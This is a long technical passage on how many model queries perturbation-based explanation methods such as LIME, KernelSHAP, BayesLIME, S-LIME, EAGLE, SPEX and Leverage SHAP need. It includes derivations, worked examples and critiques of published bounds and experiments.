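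Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, attach an interval to each attribution. They treat the queried model's output for a mask z as z·φ plus Gaussian error whose variance is inversely proportional to the mask's weight. Combining this with a prior on φ gives a posterior whose mean is the ordinary ridge estimate, so the intervals need no extra queries. The method is called BayesLIME when it uses LIME's weights and BayesSHAP when it uses KernelSHAP's.

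To predict how many more queries a run needs, the user spends a small number T₀ first and measures the average weighted squared misfit s² and the average weight π̄. For half-density masks, the variance of each attribution after T queries is about 4s²/(π̄T). The number still to go is therefore

G = 4s² / (π̄ · (W/Q)²) − T₀,

where Q is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Slack and colleagues call W the width of the interval, but in this formula it is the distance from the centre to one end. With T₀ = 200, s² = 0.04, π̄ = 0.5 and W = 0.05, the formula gives about 290 more queries. If the whole interval is to be 0.05 wide, the number is about 1,770 (this reference's arithmetic).

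Slack and colleagues checked the intervals on two tabular datasets, four ImageNet classes and seven handwritten digits, treating the result of 10,000 queries as the truth. The 95% intervals from 100 queries contained this value 91.4% to 97.2% of the time for BayesLIME and 87.9% to 98.4% for BayesSHAP. They tested G, the predicted number of queries needed, on 100 images of the digit 4, starting with 200 queries for each. The prediction ranged from 200 to 5,000 queries at the loosest precision and from 200 to 20,000 at stricter ones, and the resulting interval widths were close to those requested. Because the number varies so much between images of one digit, any fixed budget will be too large for some inputs and too small for others.

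The variance formula also shows that interactions can greatly increase the number of queries needed. Garreau and Mardaoui studied a detector that returns 1 only when all pixels of a shape are lit. If the shape spans q super-pixels and the kernel is wide, each of those super-pixels gets a coefficient of 1/2^(q−1). Estimating these coefficients with a standard error of 10% of their size takes 100 × (2^q − q − 1) queries, according to a formula derived for this reference. That is 100 queries for two super-pixels, 2,600 for five and 101,300 for ten. Dividing the same image into more super-pixels can therefore make the same shape much harder to find.

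Each interval covers only one feature, so with 20 features and exact 95% coverage, on average one interval per run misses its target. The intervals are also for the value LIME converges to as queries increase, so a feature whose effect cancels out in the binning gets a narrow interval around zero. BayesLIME reports the surrogate's misfit separately, and this number doesn't shrink to zero with more queries if the surrogate describes the model poorly.

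### S-LIME: stopping when the choice of features is stable

Someone who only wants a short list of features may not need precise values. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, designed a stopping rule for this case. They first showed that LIME's list can change between runs, using a random forest of 500 trees on breast cancer data. They explained one prediction 100 times, each time with 1,000 queries and the Lasso to select five features. Only three features appeared in every run, and their order varied.

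The Lasso adds features one at a time, at each step choosing the feature most correlated with the part of the answers that the surrogate doesn't yet explain. S-LIME compares the two leading candidates. Let ĉ₁ and ĉ₂ be their correlations, and let V be the estimated variance of the difference between their contributions per query. S-LIME accepts the leader if

ĉ₁ − ĉ₂ > Q · √(2V/T),

where Q is 1.645 for a 5% risk. The factor of 2 is there because the question is whether a fresh run would rank the candidates the same way, and a fresh run has sampling error of its own. If the test fails, S-LIME calculates a new budget,

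T′ = T · (Q/Q_obs)², with Q_obs = (ĉ₁ − ĉ₂)/√(2V/T),

draws more samples and starts the selection again. With 1,000 queries and Q_obs = 0.5, for example, the new budget is about 10,800.

Two equally important features would keep the test running forever, so Zhou and colleagues set a maximum T and accept the ranking once the algorithm reaches it. The test is stricter than necessary when both features belong on the list, because S-LIME still uses queries to decide which enters first, even though the order makes no difference.

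The rule is lenient in other ways. A 5% risk at each of five steps can add up to 25% for the list (this reference's calculation). The test also compares the leader only with the runner-up. Zhou and colleagues describe a correction that compares the leader with all remaining candidates, but they left it out of their experiments because they saw no loss of performance without it. Passing the test makes it likely only that repeated runs will agree.

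Later LIME variants include BMB-LIME, which models local nonlinearity along with uncertainty, and G-LIME, which adds global priors. Both are cited in the survey *Which LIME Should I Trust?* (2025). *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) criticises BayesLIME's optional query-selection scheme as heuristic, because the scheme ignores how close a candidate is to the original input, and proposes EAGLE as a replacement.

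### Does sparsity make LIME cheaper than KernelSHAP?

The LIME library uses ridge regression by default in the text version of October 2020, the tabular version of April 2022 and the image version that Garreau and Mardaoui analysed. Feature selection is a separate step before the fit. Karakaya and Ercetin, however, pair LIME with the Lasso and KernelSHAP with ordinary least squares when they credit LIME with an advantage from sparsity. Zhou and colleagues also describe the Lasso as often being LIME's default solver.

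LIME's default penalty is also too weak to matter at its default budgets of 5,000 queries for tables and text and 1,000 for images. In a tabular test with 5,000 queries and a wide kernel, Garreau and von Luxburg could not distinguish a penalty of 1 from no penalty, and saw clear shrinkage only at a penalty of 1,000. Default LIME without feature selection is therefore practically a dense least-squares fit, like KernelSHAP.

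LIME can still need fewer queries than KernelSHAP because of its masks and weights, even without help from sparsity. In the house example, the misfit is always 5 in size, so an equally weighted fit to half-density masks has a mean squared distance of about 400/T from its limit. KernelSHAP's is about 611/T, so LIME needs about a third fewer queries. (The comparison is this reference's own.) KernelSHAP could need fewer for a model whose misfit is concentrated on half-erased inputs.

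When T is smaller than d, the Lasso can still recover a sparse attribution, whereas ridge and least squares cannot, as the comparison of 70 queries with 601 for 600 features showed. With 1,000 queries for 60 super-pixels, correctly selecting the 5 relevant super-pixels and refitting only those reduces the total squared error across all 60 to about a twelfth, because the other 55 estimates become exactly zero. But the estimates for the 5 relevant super-pixels remain about as uncertain as before (this reference's calculation, for half-density masks).

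KernelSHAP users can also select features, and Slack and colleagues mention feature selection for both methods. A fair test of sparsity would use the same selection step for both.

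## Random, adaptive and coded masks

LIME and KernelSHAP both draw their masks at random, but the task doesn't strictly require this. Suppose that exactly one of 60 features is relevant, its effect is known, and the model has neither noise nor misfit. An analyst can number the features from 1 to 60 in binary and use six masks, one per binary digit, each keeping only the features with a one at that digit. Each model output then reveals one digit of the relevant feature's number, so six queries identify the feature.

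This scheme fails when two features are relevant. If their effects are equal, features 1 and 6 (001 and 110) give the same six answers as 2 and 5, or 3 and 4, because exactly one feature in each pair has a one at each of the last three digits. Random masks distinguish these pairs with a probability that tends to one as T grows, without having to be designed for this case. They also keep the misfit from always shifting an estimate in the same direction, as it does with the fixed masks of run A in the house example.

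### How random masks separate candidates

Shannon's coding proofs draw codewords at random because two long random sequences are unlikely to be close to each other. Karakaya and Ercetin describe random masking as producing such a codebook without deliberate design. If a single feature is relevant and has effect b, the expected answers for two candidate features differ by b whenever a mask keeps one and hides the other. Masks that keep each feature independently with probability ½ (fair-coin masks) do this half of the time, so over T queries the squared distance between the two sequences of expected answers averages b²T/2.

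If b equals the noise level σ, the typical distance after 25 queries is 3.5σ, and a decoder choosing between the two candidates picks the wrong one about 4% of the time. After 100 queries the distance has doubled and the risk is about 0.02%. (The calculations in this sub-section and the next are this reference's own.)

If two features are always hidden together, their patterns are identical and the distance stays at zero for any T. Suppose every mask for the house either keeps both area and location or hides both. Keeping both adds 160 to the price, so any two attributions that sum to 160 reproduce all the answers exactly. Ridge regression divides the credit equally and the Lasso may give all of it to one feature, but the Shapley values are 50 and 110. Checking the surrogate's fit would not expose the problem, because the interaction never shows up in these masks and the surrogate fits them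 exactly.

Karakaya and Ercetin's achievability theorem excludes this case by requiring every mask to have a positive probability, but that requirement is weak. If masks separate two features only once in 1,000 queries, those 1,000 queries provide about as much evidence on which of the two matters as two queries with fair-coin masks.

### How much one mask can reveal

The noise-free case with one relevant feature also gives a simple way to compare mask distributions. If all d features are equally likely to be the relevant one, a mask of size s keeps it with probability s/d. The answer is a yes or a no, and it carries

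h(s/d) bits, where h(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p).

With 60 features, a mask of size 30 provides one bit, while a mask that keeps or hides a single feature provides 0.12 bits. The table averages h over four distributions. Its last column gives a number of queries sufficient to identify the right feature at least 95% of the time.

| Mask distribution, d = 60 | Bits from the first query | Masks that separate two given features | Enough queries |
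|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0.99 | 50% | 10 |
| Every size from 1 to 59 equally likely | 0.73 | 34% | 16 |
| Size weighted by 1/√(s(d − s)) | 0.63 | 29% | 19 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.49 | 21% | 27 |

The second row is Leverage SHAP's distribution, and its average tends to 0.72 as d grows. KernelSHAP's average keeps falling, to 0.34 at d = 600, because small and large masks make up a growing share of its draws. At d = 60, 22% of the masks it draws keep or hide exactly one feature.

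The comparison assumes that all four distributions estimate the same quantity, which is true only when the model is linear in the mask. Consider a model with 60 features that returns 1 when five particular features are all present and 0 otherwise. Each of the five has a Shapley value of 1/5, but a fair-coin fit converges to 1/16. Correcting this by reweighting the fair-coin answers is difficult because the necessary masks are rare. Sets with fewer than 20 or more than 40 features carry 65% of the weight in the Shapley formula, but fewer than 1% of fair-coin masks have those sizes.

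KernelSHAP therefore provides less information about which feature matters but better coverage of the mask sizes that define its target. This is not necessarily the best compromise, since the distribution in the third row minimises the query bound of Li and colleagues.

### Group testing for Shapley values

KernelSHAP's mask sizes also appear in an algorithm that borrows explicitly from group testing. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, wanted to pay the people who contribute training data. Their "features" are data points, and one query means training a model on a subset of the data and measuring its accuracy. In the notation used here, the algorithm rests on the identity

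φᵢ − φⱼ = Z · E[(zᵢ − zⱼ) · v(z)], with Z = 2·(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(d − 1)),

where the mask z has KernelSHAP's size distribution. The algorithm estimates this difference for every pair from the same T answers, then looks for values that match the differences and add up to the right total.

Jia and colleagues state that their estimates are within ε of the true values with high probability after a number of evaluations that grows like d·(log d)², compared with d²·log d for permutation sampling. This figure is a correction, since their acknowledgements mention an error in the complexity given earlier.

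Wang and Jia (2023) later improved the constants in *A Note on "Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value"*. They tightened the proof and added a dummy player, an invented data point that never changes the answer and so has a Shapley value of zero. Each real point's Shapley value is therefore its difference from the dummy's, which leaves d differences to estimate instead of d(d − 1)/2.

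For d = 20, answers between 0 and 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the 2019 theorem requires 6.4 million queries, the tighter proof 2.0 million, and the version with the dummy player 363,000. The permutation-sampling bound that Jia and colleagues use as a baseline gives 535,000 (this reference's arithmetic from the published formulas). The gain at this size is modest, and Wang and Jia report that several later studies, including their own, found no clear advantage over permutation sampling in practice.

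They explain that the algorithm reuses answers less than it appears to. If a mask keeps both i and j, or hides both, the factor zᵢ − zⱼ is zero and the answer contributes nothing to the estimate for that pair. The share of masks useful for a given pair is 2/Z, or 21% at d = 60, as in the table above. Permutation sampling uses each answer for at most two features, but it measures marginal contributions directly, and these vary much less than whole answers.

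Jia and colleagues also applied compressed sensing, for cases where a few data points stand out and the rest have nearly equal values. They give the number of evaluations as order d·log log d in one place and d·log d·log log d in another. Their motivating example, a set of 1,000 handwritten digits, is only loosely sparse, since the 367 most valuable images together account for just half of the total value.

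### EAGLE's choice of masks

All the masks so far come from a distribution fixed in advance. EAGLE (Expected Active Gain for Local Explanations), the method proposed in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, instead scores candidate masks and queries the ones that promise the most information. It uses the same Bayesian linear surrogate as BayesLIME. After some queries, the uncertainty about φ is σ²V, where

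V⁻¹ = I + Σ π(z)·z zᵀ,

π(z) is LIME's weight for closeness to the original input, and the sum runs over the masks queried so far. The expected reduction in entropy is largest for the candidate with the highest

π(z) · zᵀVz.

The factor zᵀVz measures the remaining uncertainty in the surrogate's prediction for z, and BayesLIME's optional selection scheme uses it too. EAGLE multiplies it by π(z), so a distant mask needs a larger zᵀVz to be worth querying.

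In an example constructed for this reference, with 60 features, 0–1 masks and equal weights, this rule first picks the all-ones mask, which supplies 3.0 bits about φ. Repeating that mask would add only 0.5 bits, because the surrogate's estimate of the sum of the attributions is already fairly precise. A mask that hides half of the features would add 2.0 bits, so the rule picks one of those next. EAGLE thus avoids repeating a single query, even though repetition is the policy implied by the query channel's definition of capacity.

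V contains the masks and their weights but not the model's outputs. The outputs affect the estimate of σ², but this scales every candidate's score by the same factor without changing their ranking. Apart from the random draw of candidates, an analyst could therefore list all of EAGLE's masks before querying the model. EAGLE adapts only to the masks it has already used, so it cannot concentrate on features that turn out to matter.

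The paper claims that the number of queries grows linearly with d, as (d + log(1/δ))/(κε²), where κ is a lower bound on how much information an average query adds about the least explored direction of φ. The paper treats κ as a constant, but it also assumes that every mask has length at most 1. A query's information is then spread over d directions, so κ is at most 1/d and the formula grows at least as fast as d².

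Ordinary 0–1 masks restore the linear rate. They must be divided by √d to meet the length limit, which multiplies the attributions and their tolerance by √d. The bound is then of order d/ε² when κ is of order 1/d and the length of φ stays fixed (this reference's derivation). Fair-coin masks also achieve such a κ, so the bound does not show that choosing masks by information gain beats drawing them at random. The bound also assumes a linear model with independent Gaussian noise.

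The experimental results are more favourable. The experiments covered 50 inputs from each of four tabular and two image datasets, with 500 queries per explanation, and compared the top five features between repeated runs. Agreement was measured by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of shared features divided by the number that appear in either list, so two five-feature lists with four features in common score 0.67. EAGLE's average score ranged from 0.78 to 0.86 across the datasets, compared with 0.65 to 0.77 for LIME. EAGLE scored higher than BayesLIME on all six datasets, but came second to GLIME on ImageNet, with 0.83 against 0.92, and to the tree-based Tilia on one tabular dataset.

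EAGLE needed 310 to 390 queries to shrink the surrogate's uncertainty as much as BayesLIME did with 500. This saving is expected, because the measure depends only on V, which EAGLE is designed to shrink. In most cases, EAGLE needed 60 to 240 queries to match BayesLIME's 500-query score for consistent signs and rankings. Part of that consistency may come from the prior, since strengthening its pull toward zero also raised the score, up to a point. Neither measure compares the attributions with the true ones.

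Selecting masks also takes time. For a random forest on the COMPAS data, 500 queries took 8.2 seconds with EAGLE and 0.11 seconds with LIME. LIME could run roughly 40,000 more random queries in the extra time EAGLE took (this reference's arithmetic). The extra selection time looks more worthwhile when each query is slow or costs money.

### When adaptivity can help

Adaptive masks save queries when the model's answer to one mask changes which mask is worth trying next. They save nothing when there is a single relevant feature, because repeatedly halving the set of candidates takes six queries, the same number as the fixed, numbered masks. They help when there are several relevant features of unknown size. If keeping 30 features leaves the model's answer at the baseline, all 30 are probably irrelevant, and later masks no longer have to tell them apart. According to group-testing theory, this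 advantage disappears in large problems with few relevant features.

Close calls offer another opening. Suppose that after 200 random queries two features compete for the last place in an explanation. The analyst can now choose masks that keep exactly one of the two, and each such query adds b² to the squared distance between their patterns. Fair-coin masks add half of that on average and KernelSHAP's masks a fifth, so settling the contest takes about half or a fifth as many queries. (The example is this reference's own.)

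A method can also use the model's outputs to improve the estimate without changing the masks. Adalina, for example, subtracts the outputs' estimated mean. Because the masks don't depend on the outputs, the analyst can run all queries in parallel, whereas a method that adapts its masks has to wait for earlier outputs.

### SPEX and coded masks

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) builds its masks from an error-correcting code. Its surrogate also includes interactions between features. It uses a Fourier transform for functions of zeros and ones, which assigns a coefficient F(A) to every set A of features. The model's output for a mask is the sum of all 2^d coefficients, with the sign of F(A) flipped if the mask keeps an odd number of the features in A.

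In the house example, only five of the 16 coefficients are nonzero (this reference's calculation): 240 for the empty set, −25 for area, −55 for location, 15 for age, and 5 for area and location together. The last is the ±5 misfit seen earlier, which becomes part of the signal once the surrogate has a term for that pair.

SPEX assumes that few coefficients are large and that these belong to small sets. It finds them as follows:

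1. A random rule generates 256 related masks. Transforming their answers yields 256 totals, each the sum of the coefficients of many different sets. If few coefficients are large, many totals contain at most one of them.
2. SPEX repeats the 256 queries with certain features toggled, so that kept features become hidden and hidden ones kept. This flips the sign of F(A) if it toggles an odd number of the features in A, and each repeat therefore reveals one bit about which set A is.
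3. A BCH code, a standard error-correcting code, determines which features to toggle. Toggling 1,000 features one at a time would take 1,000 repeats, but the code identifies any set of up to five features in about 5·log₂ 1000, or 50.
4. SPEX does all this with three random rules. A coefficient found in one total can be subtracted from the others that contain it, which may leave a single large coefficient there too.

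Taken one at a time, nearly all of these masks look like fair-coin masks. The code lies in the relations between them. The number of queries is about

3 · 2⁸ · 5 · log₂ d,

which is 25,500 for 100 features and 38,300 for 1,000 (this reference's arithmetic). All the masks are known beforehand, so the queries can run in parallel.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews with DistilBERT, a small language model, and on two question-answering datasets with a three-billion-parameter Llama model. They measured faithfulness as R², the share of the variation in the model's answers that the surrogate reproduces, on 10,000 new random masks per input. On long inputs, SPEX was up to 20% more faithful than methods that give each feature a single number. For one question about a text of 128 sentences, the most important three-way interaction SPEX found was between exactly the three sentences that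 human annotators had marked as necessary. For vision-language models, they reported only one picture, in which SPEX found a positive interaction between a dog and a basketball.

SPEX has no recovery theorem, and Kang and colleagues leave the theory to later work. They report that the earlier algorithm SPEX is based on failed on every problem they tried, and that SPEX can also fail if the model's interactions aren't sparse.

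### The price of naming interactions

Interactions enlarge the list of candidate explanations. With d = 100 there are 4,950 possible pairs, and 79 million possible sets of one to five features. Naming 5 relevant features out of 100 takes 26 bits. Naming 3 interacting pairs as well takes another 34, for a total of 60. (The calculations in this sub-section are this reference's own.)

Including pairs of features in the surrogate can reduce the number of queries needed if the pairs explain enough of the misfit. For example, the single features might contribute a variance of 1 across random masks, the pairs 0.5 and pure noise 0.1. If the surrogate leaves out the pairs, their variance acts as noise, raising the total noise to 0.6. Under Gaussian formulas, each answer then supplies at most 0.71 bits, so an explanation of 26 bits needs at least 37 queries. With the pairs included, each answer can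 supply 2.0 bits, and the minimum falls to 31 queries even though the explanation contains more information.

If the pairs contribute a variance of only 0.05, modelling them raises the minimum from 18 queries to 35. These ratios have all the weaknesses of the entropy condition and show only that modelling pairs can either raise or lower the minimum.

Kang and colleagues give formulas that convert Fourier coefficients into common attribution measures. A feature's Shapley value depends only on the coefficients of sets with an odd number of features, so the coefficient of 5 for area and location leaves area's Shapley value at 50. Modelling the pair still removes a source of sampling error, as does matching each mask with its complement.

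### ProxySPEX returns to random masks

SPEX needs too many queries to be practical for large models. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) put the number at about 20,000 for 100 features and report equally faithful explanations with about a tenth as many. They noticed that important interactions tend to be hierarchical, meaning that if three features interact strongly, the pairs among them usually matter too. In 20 samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, they took the largest interactions and removed one feature at a time from each. On average, more than 80% of the resulting smaller sets were also among the largest interactions.

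Hierarchy greatly reduces the entropy. If the three interacting pairs can only contain features from the relevant five, there are 10 possible pairs instead of 4,950, and identifying the three that interact takes 7 bits instead of 34 (this reference's arithmetic).

ProxySPEX uses fair-coin masks instead of coded ones. It fits gradient-boosted trees to the model's outputs, adding small decision trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. These trees capture hierarchical interactions easily because they can split on one feature and then on a second within the resulting branch. ProxySPEX then computes the Fourier coefficients from the trees without further queries. About 200 coefficients were enough to preserve the trees' faithfulness.

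Butler and colleagues tested budgets of 2 to 8 times d·log₂ d, a rule they call heuristic. For an image and caption with 85 features, that is about 1,090 to 4,360 queries. Across three language datasets and one image-captioning dataset with the vision-language model CLIP, ProxySPEX was on average about 15% to 25% more faithful than the Lasso. The Lasso stopped improving as T grew, as expected once misfit dominates its error. SPEX caught up with the Lasso only at the largest budgets.

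Faithfulness on random masks is a poor way to judge Shapley values. Butler and colleagues note that SHAP's R² can fall below zero, meaning it predicts worse than a constant. This can happen even when the Shapley values are exact. For a model that returns 1 only if five features are all present, a surrogate built from the exact values of 1/5 has an R² of −7.9 on fair-coin masks (this reference's calculation). The surrogate predicts about 0.5 for a typical mask, while the model almost always returns 0.

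The savings also depend on the hierarchy. If a model responds only to whether an even or an odd number of three features is present, one Fourier coefficient describes it completely, and no single feature or pair has any effect. SPEX's code can identify that coefficient directly. Greedy trees may miss it even after many queries, because no first split reduces their error.

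## Simulations in which the true attribution is known

Researchers can measure an explanation's error only if they know the correct explanation. One way to know it is to invent the model. Karakaya and Ercetin do this in all four of their experiments, using formulas called oracles in place of a trained black-box model. They report the results only as plotted curves and heatmaps. Another way is to use a trained model small or simple enough for its Shapley values to be computed exactly, as in several benchmarks of KernelSHAP and its successors.

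### Finding two features among twelve

In the first experiment, Karakaya and Ercetin pick 2 of 12 features at random for each trial, draw the attributions of those two from a standard normal distribution and set the other ten to zero. The oracle returns the sum of the attributions that the mask keeps, plus noise with σ = 0.1. Three decoders receive the same random masks and answers. Exhaustive search compares all 66 pairs, while the Lasso and ordinary least squares fit all 12 features and report the two with the largest coefficients. All three therefore use the fact that k = 2, and a trial counts as a success only if the decoder returns exactly the right pair.

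Exhaustive search needs the fewest queries to succeed, followed by the Lasso and then least squares, as sparse-recovery theory predicts. Karakaya and Ercetin call the distance between the curves for exhaustive search and the Lasso the algorithmic gap. They don't report the Lasso's penalty, so some of that gap may come from the choice of penalty.

They compare the curves with a threshold, T_IT, which is the smallest number of queries at which the answers carry as many bits about φ as it takes to name the support:

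T_IT = the smallest T for which I(φ; Yᵀ | Zᵀ) exceeds H(S).

Here H(S) is log₂ 66, or 6.0 bits. The information on the left has no closed formula for sparse attributions, so they estimate it by simulation:

1. Draw an attribution vector, T masks and T answers from the model.
2. Calculate the probability density of those answers under the attribution that produced them.
3. Draw many other attribution vectors from the prior, calculate the density of the same answers under each, and average.
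4. Take the base-2 logarithm of the first density divided by the average. Repeat from step 1 and average the logarithms.

If the true attribution explains the answers 64 times better than a typical draw from the prior does, that trial contributes 6 bits.

### Why T_IT is too optimistic

The estimate also counts bits about the sizes of the attributions, so it can reach H(S) before the answers identify the support. This means T_IT can be too low but not too high.

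In this experiment it is much too low. Suppose each mask keeps each feature with probability ½. Even if a helper revealed which two features were relevant, three answers would supply an average of 5.8 bits about their sizes. The little that three answers reveal about location is enough to bring the total above 6.0, so T_IT is at most 3. But three random masks give many of the 12 features identical patterns. Even without noise, the best decoder would name the right pair at most 32% of the time after three queries and 74% after five. This ceiling doesn't pass 95% until the eighth query. (The calculations in this sub-section are this reference's own.)

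Karakaya and Ercetin write that exhaustive search succeeds at budgets close to T_IT. But the gap is five queries, so reliable recovery takes more than twice the threshold.

The simulation method adds a smaller error in the same direction because step 3 averages a limited number of draws. The logarithm of such an average tends to be too low, which makes the estimated information too high. The number of draws needed is on the order of 2 to the power of the information in bits, so a few thousand are plenty at 6 bits. Karakaya and Ercetin don't report how many they used.

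Their plot also has a vertical line at T = k·log(d/k), labelled as the analytic lower bound. With base-2 logarithms, the line is at 5.2 queries. But the bound in their theorem divides this quantity by the capacity C, which is 3.8 bits in this setting, so the actual bound is 1.4, which rounds up to two queries. With noise of σ = 1, C would fall to 0.79 bits and the bound would rise to 6.5, but the line wouldn't move. The information curve therefore crosses H(S) near the line only because of the chosen noise level, and the crossing doesn't support the theorem.

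### Cutting a photograph into more pieces

The second experiment uses a standard test photograph of an astronaut. A rectangle around the face marks the relevant pixels. An algorithm cuts the photograph into d super-pixels, and the true importance of each one is the share of it inside the rectangle. The oracle returns the total brightness of the visible pixels in the rectangle, plus Gaussian noise. A linear regression then estimates one coefficient per super-pixel, and Karakaya and Ercetin measure the correlation between the resulting map and the true one. They describe the regression as ridge in the text and as Lasso in the figure caption.

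With T fixed at 300, the correlation is high when d is well below 150, then falls quickly as d increases and nears zero around d = 300. In a separate illustration with T = 800, a heatmap over about 60 super-pixels highlights the face, but one over about 10,000 single pixels doesn't.

Karakaya and Ercetin attribute the collapse to entropy, as in their critical-resolution theorem. The table shows what this explanation would require. The last column is a rough guide based on Wainwright's threshold for the Lasso.

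| Features d | Relevant k | Queries T | Bits to name the support | Bits per query | Queries the Lasso needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6 | 300 | 26 | 0.09 | 55 |
| 300 | 10 | 300 | 60 | 0.20 | 124 |
| 300 | 30 | 300 | 137 | 0.46 | 367 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 800 | 111 | 0.14 | 195 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 800 | 4,700 | 5.9 | 19,200 |

(The table and the remaining calculations in this sub-section are this reference's own.)

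If k stays at 10, as the definition of critical resolution assumes, identifying the support at the point of collapse requires only 0.2 bits per query. Entropy could explain the failure only if noise reduced the information in each answer below that. The 10,000-pixel case would be even easier: with 800 queries, it would require 0.14 bits per query and have about four times as many queries as the Lasso needs.

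There is a more ordinary explanation. At d = 300 and T = 300, the regression has as many unknowns as equations. For least squares with half-density masks, the total squared error from noise is roughly

4σ² · d/(T − d − 1).

With 300 queries, this is about 1σ² for 60 super-pixels, 4σ² for 150, 37σ² for 270 and 129σ² for 290. A ridge penalty reduces the increase by an amount that depends on the penalty's strength. At the pixel level, 800 queries leave most of the 10,000 coefficients undetermined. A weakly penalised ridge fit recovers only about 8% of the squared length of the true map, which limits the correlation to about 0.28 even without noise.

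Doubling the budget from 300 to 600 queries would distinguish between the two explanations. If regression is the cause, the collapse should move from 300 super-pixels to around 600. If entropy is the cause, and if k stays at 10 and the information doubles with the budget, the collapse should move to about 19,000 super-pixels. Karakaya and Ercetin place their reference lines at T/2 and T, where they should be under the regression explanation.

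The entropy explanation works better if the face covers a fixed share of the photograph, because k then grows with d and the entropy grows in proportion to d rather than log d. Specifying a face that fills a tenth of 10,000 pixels takes about 4,700 bits, or 5.9 bits for each of 800 queries, which is more than a noisy oracle is likely to supply. Finer patches also make the answers less informative, because the share of the face left visible varies less from one random mask to another. Its standard deviation is 0.20 with 6 face patches and only 0.016 with 1,000, so the same noise hides more of the signal.

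But even 4,700 bits are needed only if the relevant pixels could be any set of 1,000. The relevant region in this experiment is a rectangle, and a grid of 100 by 100 pixels contains only about 25.5 million rectangles, so 25 bits are enough to identify the right one. A decoder that searched only rectangles could find the face at full resolution with far fewer queries than one that has to consider every set of pixels. The experiment therefore shows that a general linear fit fails when the image has too many pieces for the number of queries, but not that every decoder would fail.

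### Entropy against estimated information

In the third experiment, Karakaya and Ercetin return to the photograph, but the answers now come from the linear model with Gaussian noise. They plot the entropy of the support, the estimated information and the quality of a Lasso explanation, measured by correlation, against the number of super-pixels, d. The entropy rises with d while the information stays roughly flat, and the correlation drops where the two curves cross. They call this a "direct validation" of their theory and describe the failure as inevitable for any decoder.

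The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the information estimate becomes unreliable as the number of bits grows. For a support of 60 bits, step 3 of the simulation would need on the order of 2⁶⁰, or 10¹⁸, draws from the prior before one was likely to land on the right support. With a million draws, the method can be trusted up to roughly 20 bits. Beyond that it tends to overestimate, by an amount that depends on the noise and the number of draws, so the position of the crossing point may depend on them too. (This objection is this reference's own.)

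The theorem is about identifying every member of S correctly, but the experiment measures correlation with the true map, which can be high even when a map includes a wrong super-pixel. The experiment also tests only the Lasso. Showing that every decoder fails would require an exhaustive search, which for 10 relevant super-pixels out of 300 means about 10¹⁸ regressions.

### Noise and curvature

The last experiment has fewer queries than features. The k relevant attributions are each +1 or −1, and the oracle returns

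Y = z·φ + α · zᵀQz + noise,

where Q is a fixed symmetric matrix of interactions between features and α sets their strength. At α = 1, the interactions are as strong on average as the linear part. Ridge regression and the Lasso each report the k largest coefficients, and Karakaya and Ercetin count how often the reported set is wrong.

The first simulations set α to zero and vary the noise. As the noise weakens, both decoders go from almost always failing to almost never failing, and the Lasso begins to succeed at a higher noise level than ridge regression. The next simulations remove the noise and vary α. As the interactions get stronger, both decoders develop an error floor, a failure rate that doesn't approach zero even where the linear part is still stronger than the interactions.

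Karakaya and Ercetin interpret the floor as a limit on the information in the answers, but demonstrate it only for linear fits. A decoder that knew α and Q could subtract the interaction term from every answer, which would remove the effect of curvature. If Q is unknown, fewer than 60 answers cannot determine the interactions of all 1,770 pairs of 60 features. How much information the answers provide about the attribution then depends on what the decoder can assume about Q, for instance that few pairs interact. The simulation doesn't vary these assumptions.

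The scoring creates another problem. It treats φ as the right answer, but φ is no longer the Shapley attribution once the features interact. Each interaction adds equally to the Shapley values of its two features, so feature i has the value

φᵢ + α · (sum of row i of Q).

A fair-coin linear fit converges to the same number. With strong interactions, a feature outside S can therefore have a larger Shapley value than a feature in S. An explainer that returned exact Shapley values would then name the wrong set by this standard, however many queries it made. Part of the error floor may therefore come from scoring explainers against S when they estimate something else (this reference's derivation). The effect disappears if every row of Q sums to zero.

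### Leverage SHAP against exact Shapley values

Benchmarks on trained models can score estimates against the exact Shapley values. Musco and Witter trained ensembles of decision trees on eight datasets from the SHAP library, with between 4 and about 100 features. For trees, Tree SHAP computes the values exactly without querying every mask. They then ran Leverage SHAP, which gives every mask size equal weight in sampling, 100 times at each budget of 5, 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 queries per feature.

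Error here is the squared distance from the true values divided by the squared length of the true attribution vector. Averaged over datasets and budgets, Leverage SHAP's error was 50% of that of the SHAP library's KernelSHAP, leaving out cases where both methods had queried every mask. The ratio averages 25% on the three small datasets included and 65% on the four larger ones, where it ranges from 49% to 75% (this reference's averages of the published ratios). With 60 or more features, Leverage SHAP should therefore reduce the error by about a third. Since squared error falls roughly in proportion to 1/T, it should match the library's accuracy with about two thirds of the queries.

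Pairing each mask with its complement affected the error more than the choice of mask sizes did. The table gives the mean error at 10 queries per feature for the larger datasets. The first column of errors is for a basic KernelSHAP that draws masks independently. The SHAP library's version and the standard Leverage SHAP both use pairing.

| Dataset | Basic KernelSHAP | SHAP library | Leverage SHAP without pairing | Leverage SHAP |
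|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated | 0.047 | 0.012 | 0.031 | 0.0066 |
| Independent | 0.027 | 0.0051 | 0.016 | 0.0026 |
| NHANES | 0.054 | 0.0071 | 0.033 | 0.0051 |
| Communities | 0.118 | 0.023 | 0.067 | 0.014 |

Communities has 101 features, so its row is for runs of about 1,010 queries. Expressed as distances, the errors in that row are about 34% of the length of the true attribution vector for basic KernelSHAP, 15% for the library and 12% for Leverage SHAP.

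Musco and Witter also added random noise to the model's outputs, using 10 queries per feature. Leverage SHAP remained more accurate than the library's version when the noise had a standard deviation of up to 0.1. At 0.5 and above, noise caused most of the error in both methods, and the library's version was slightly more accurate on some datasets.

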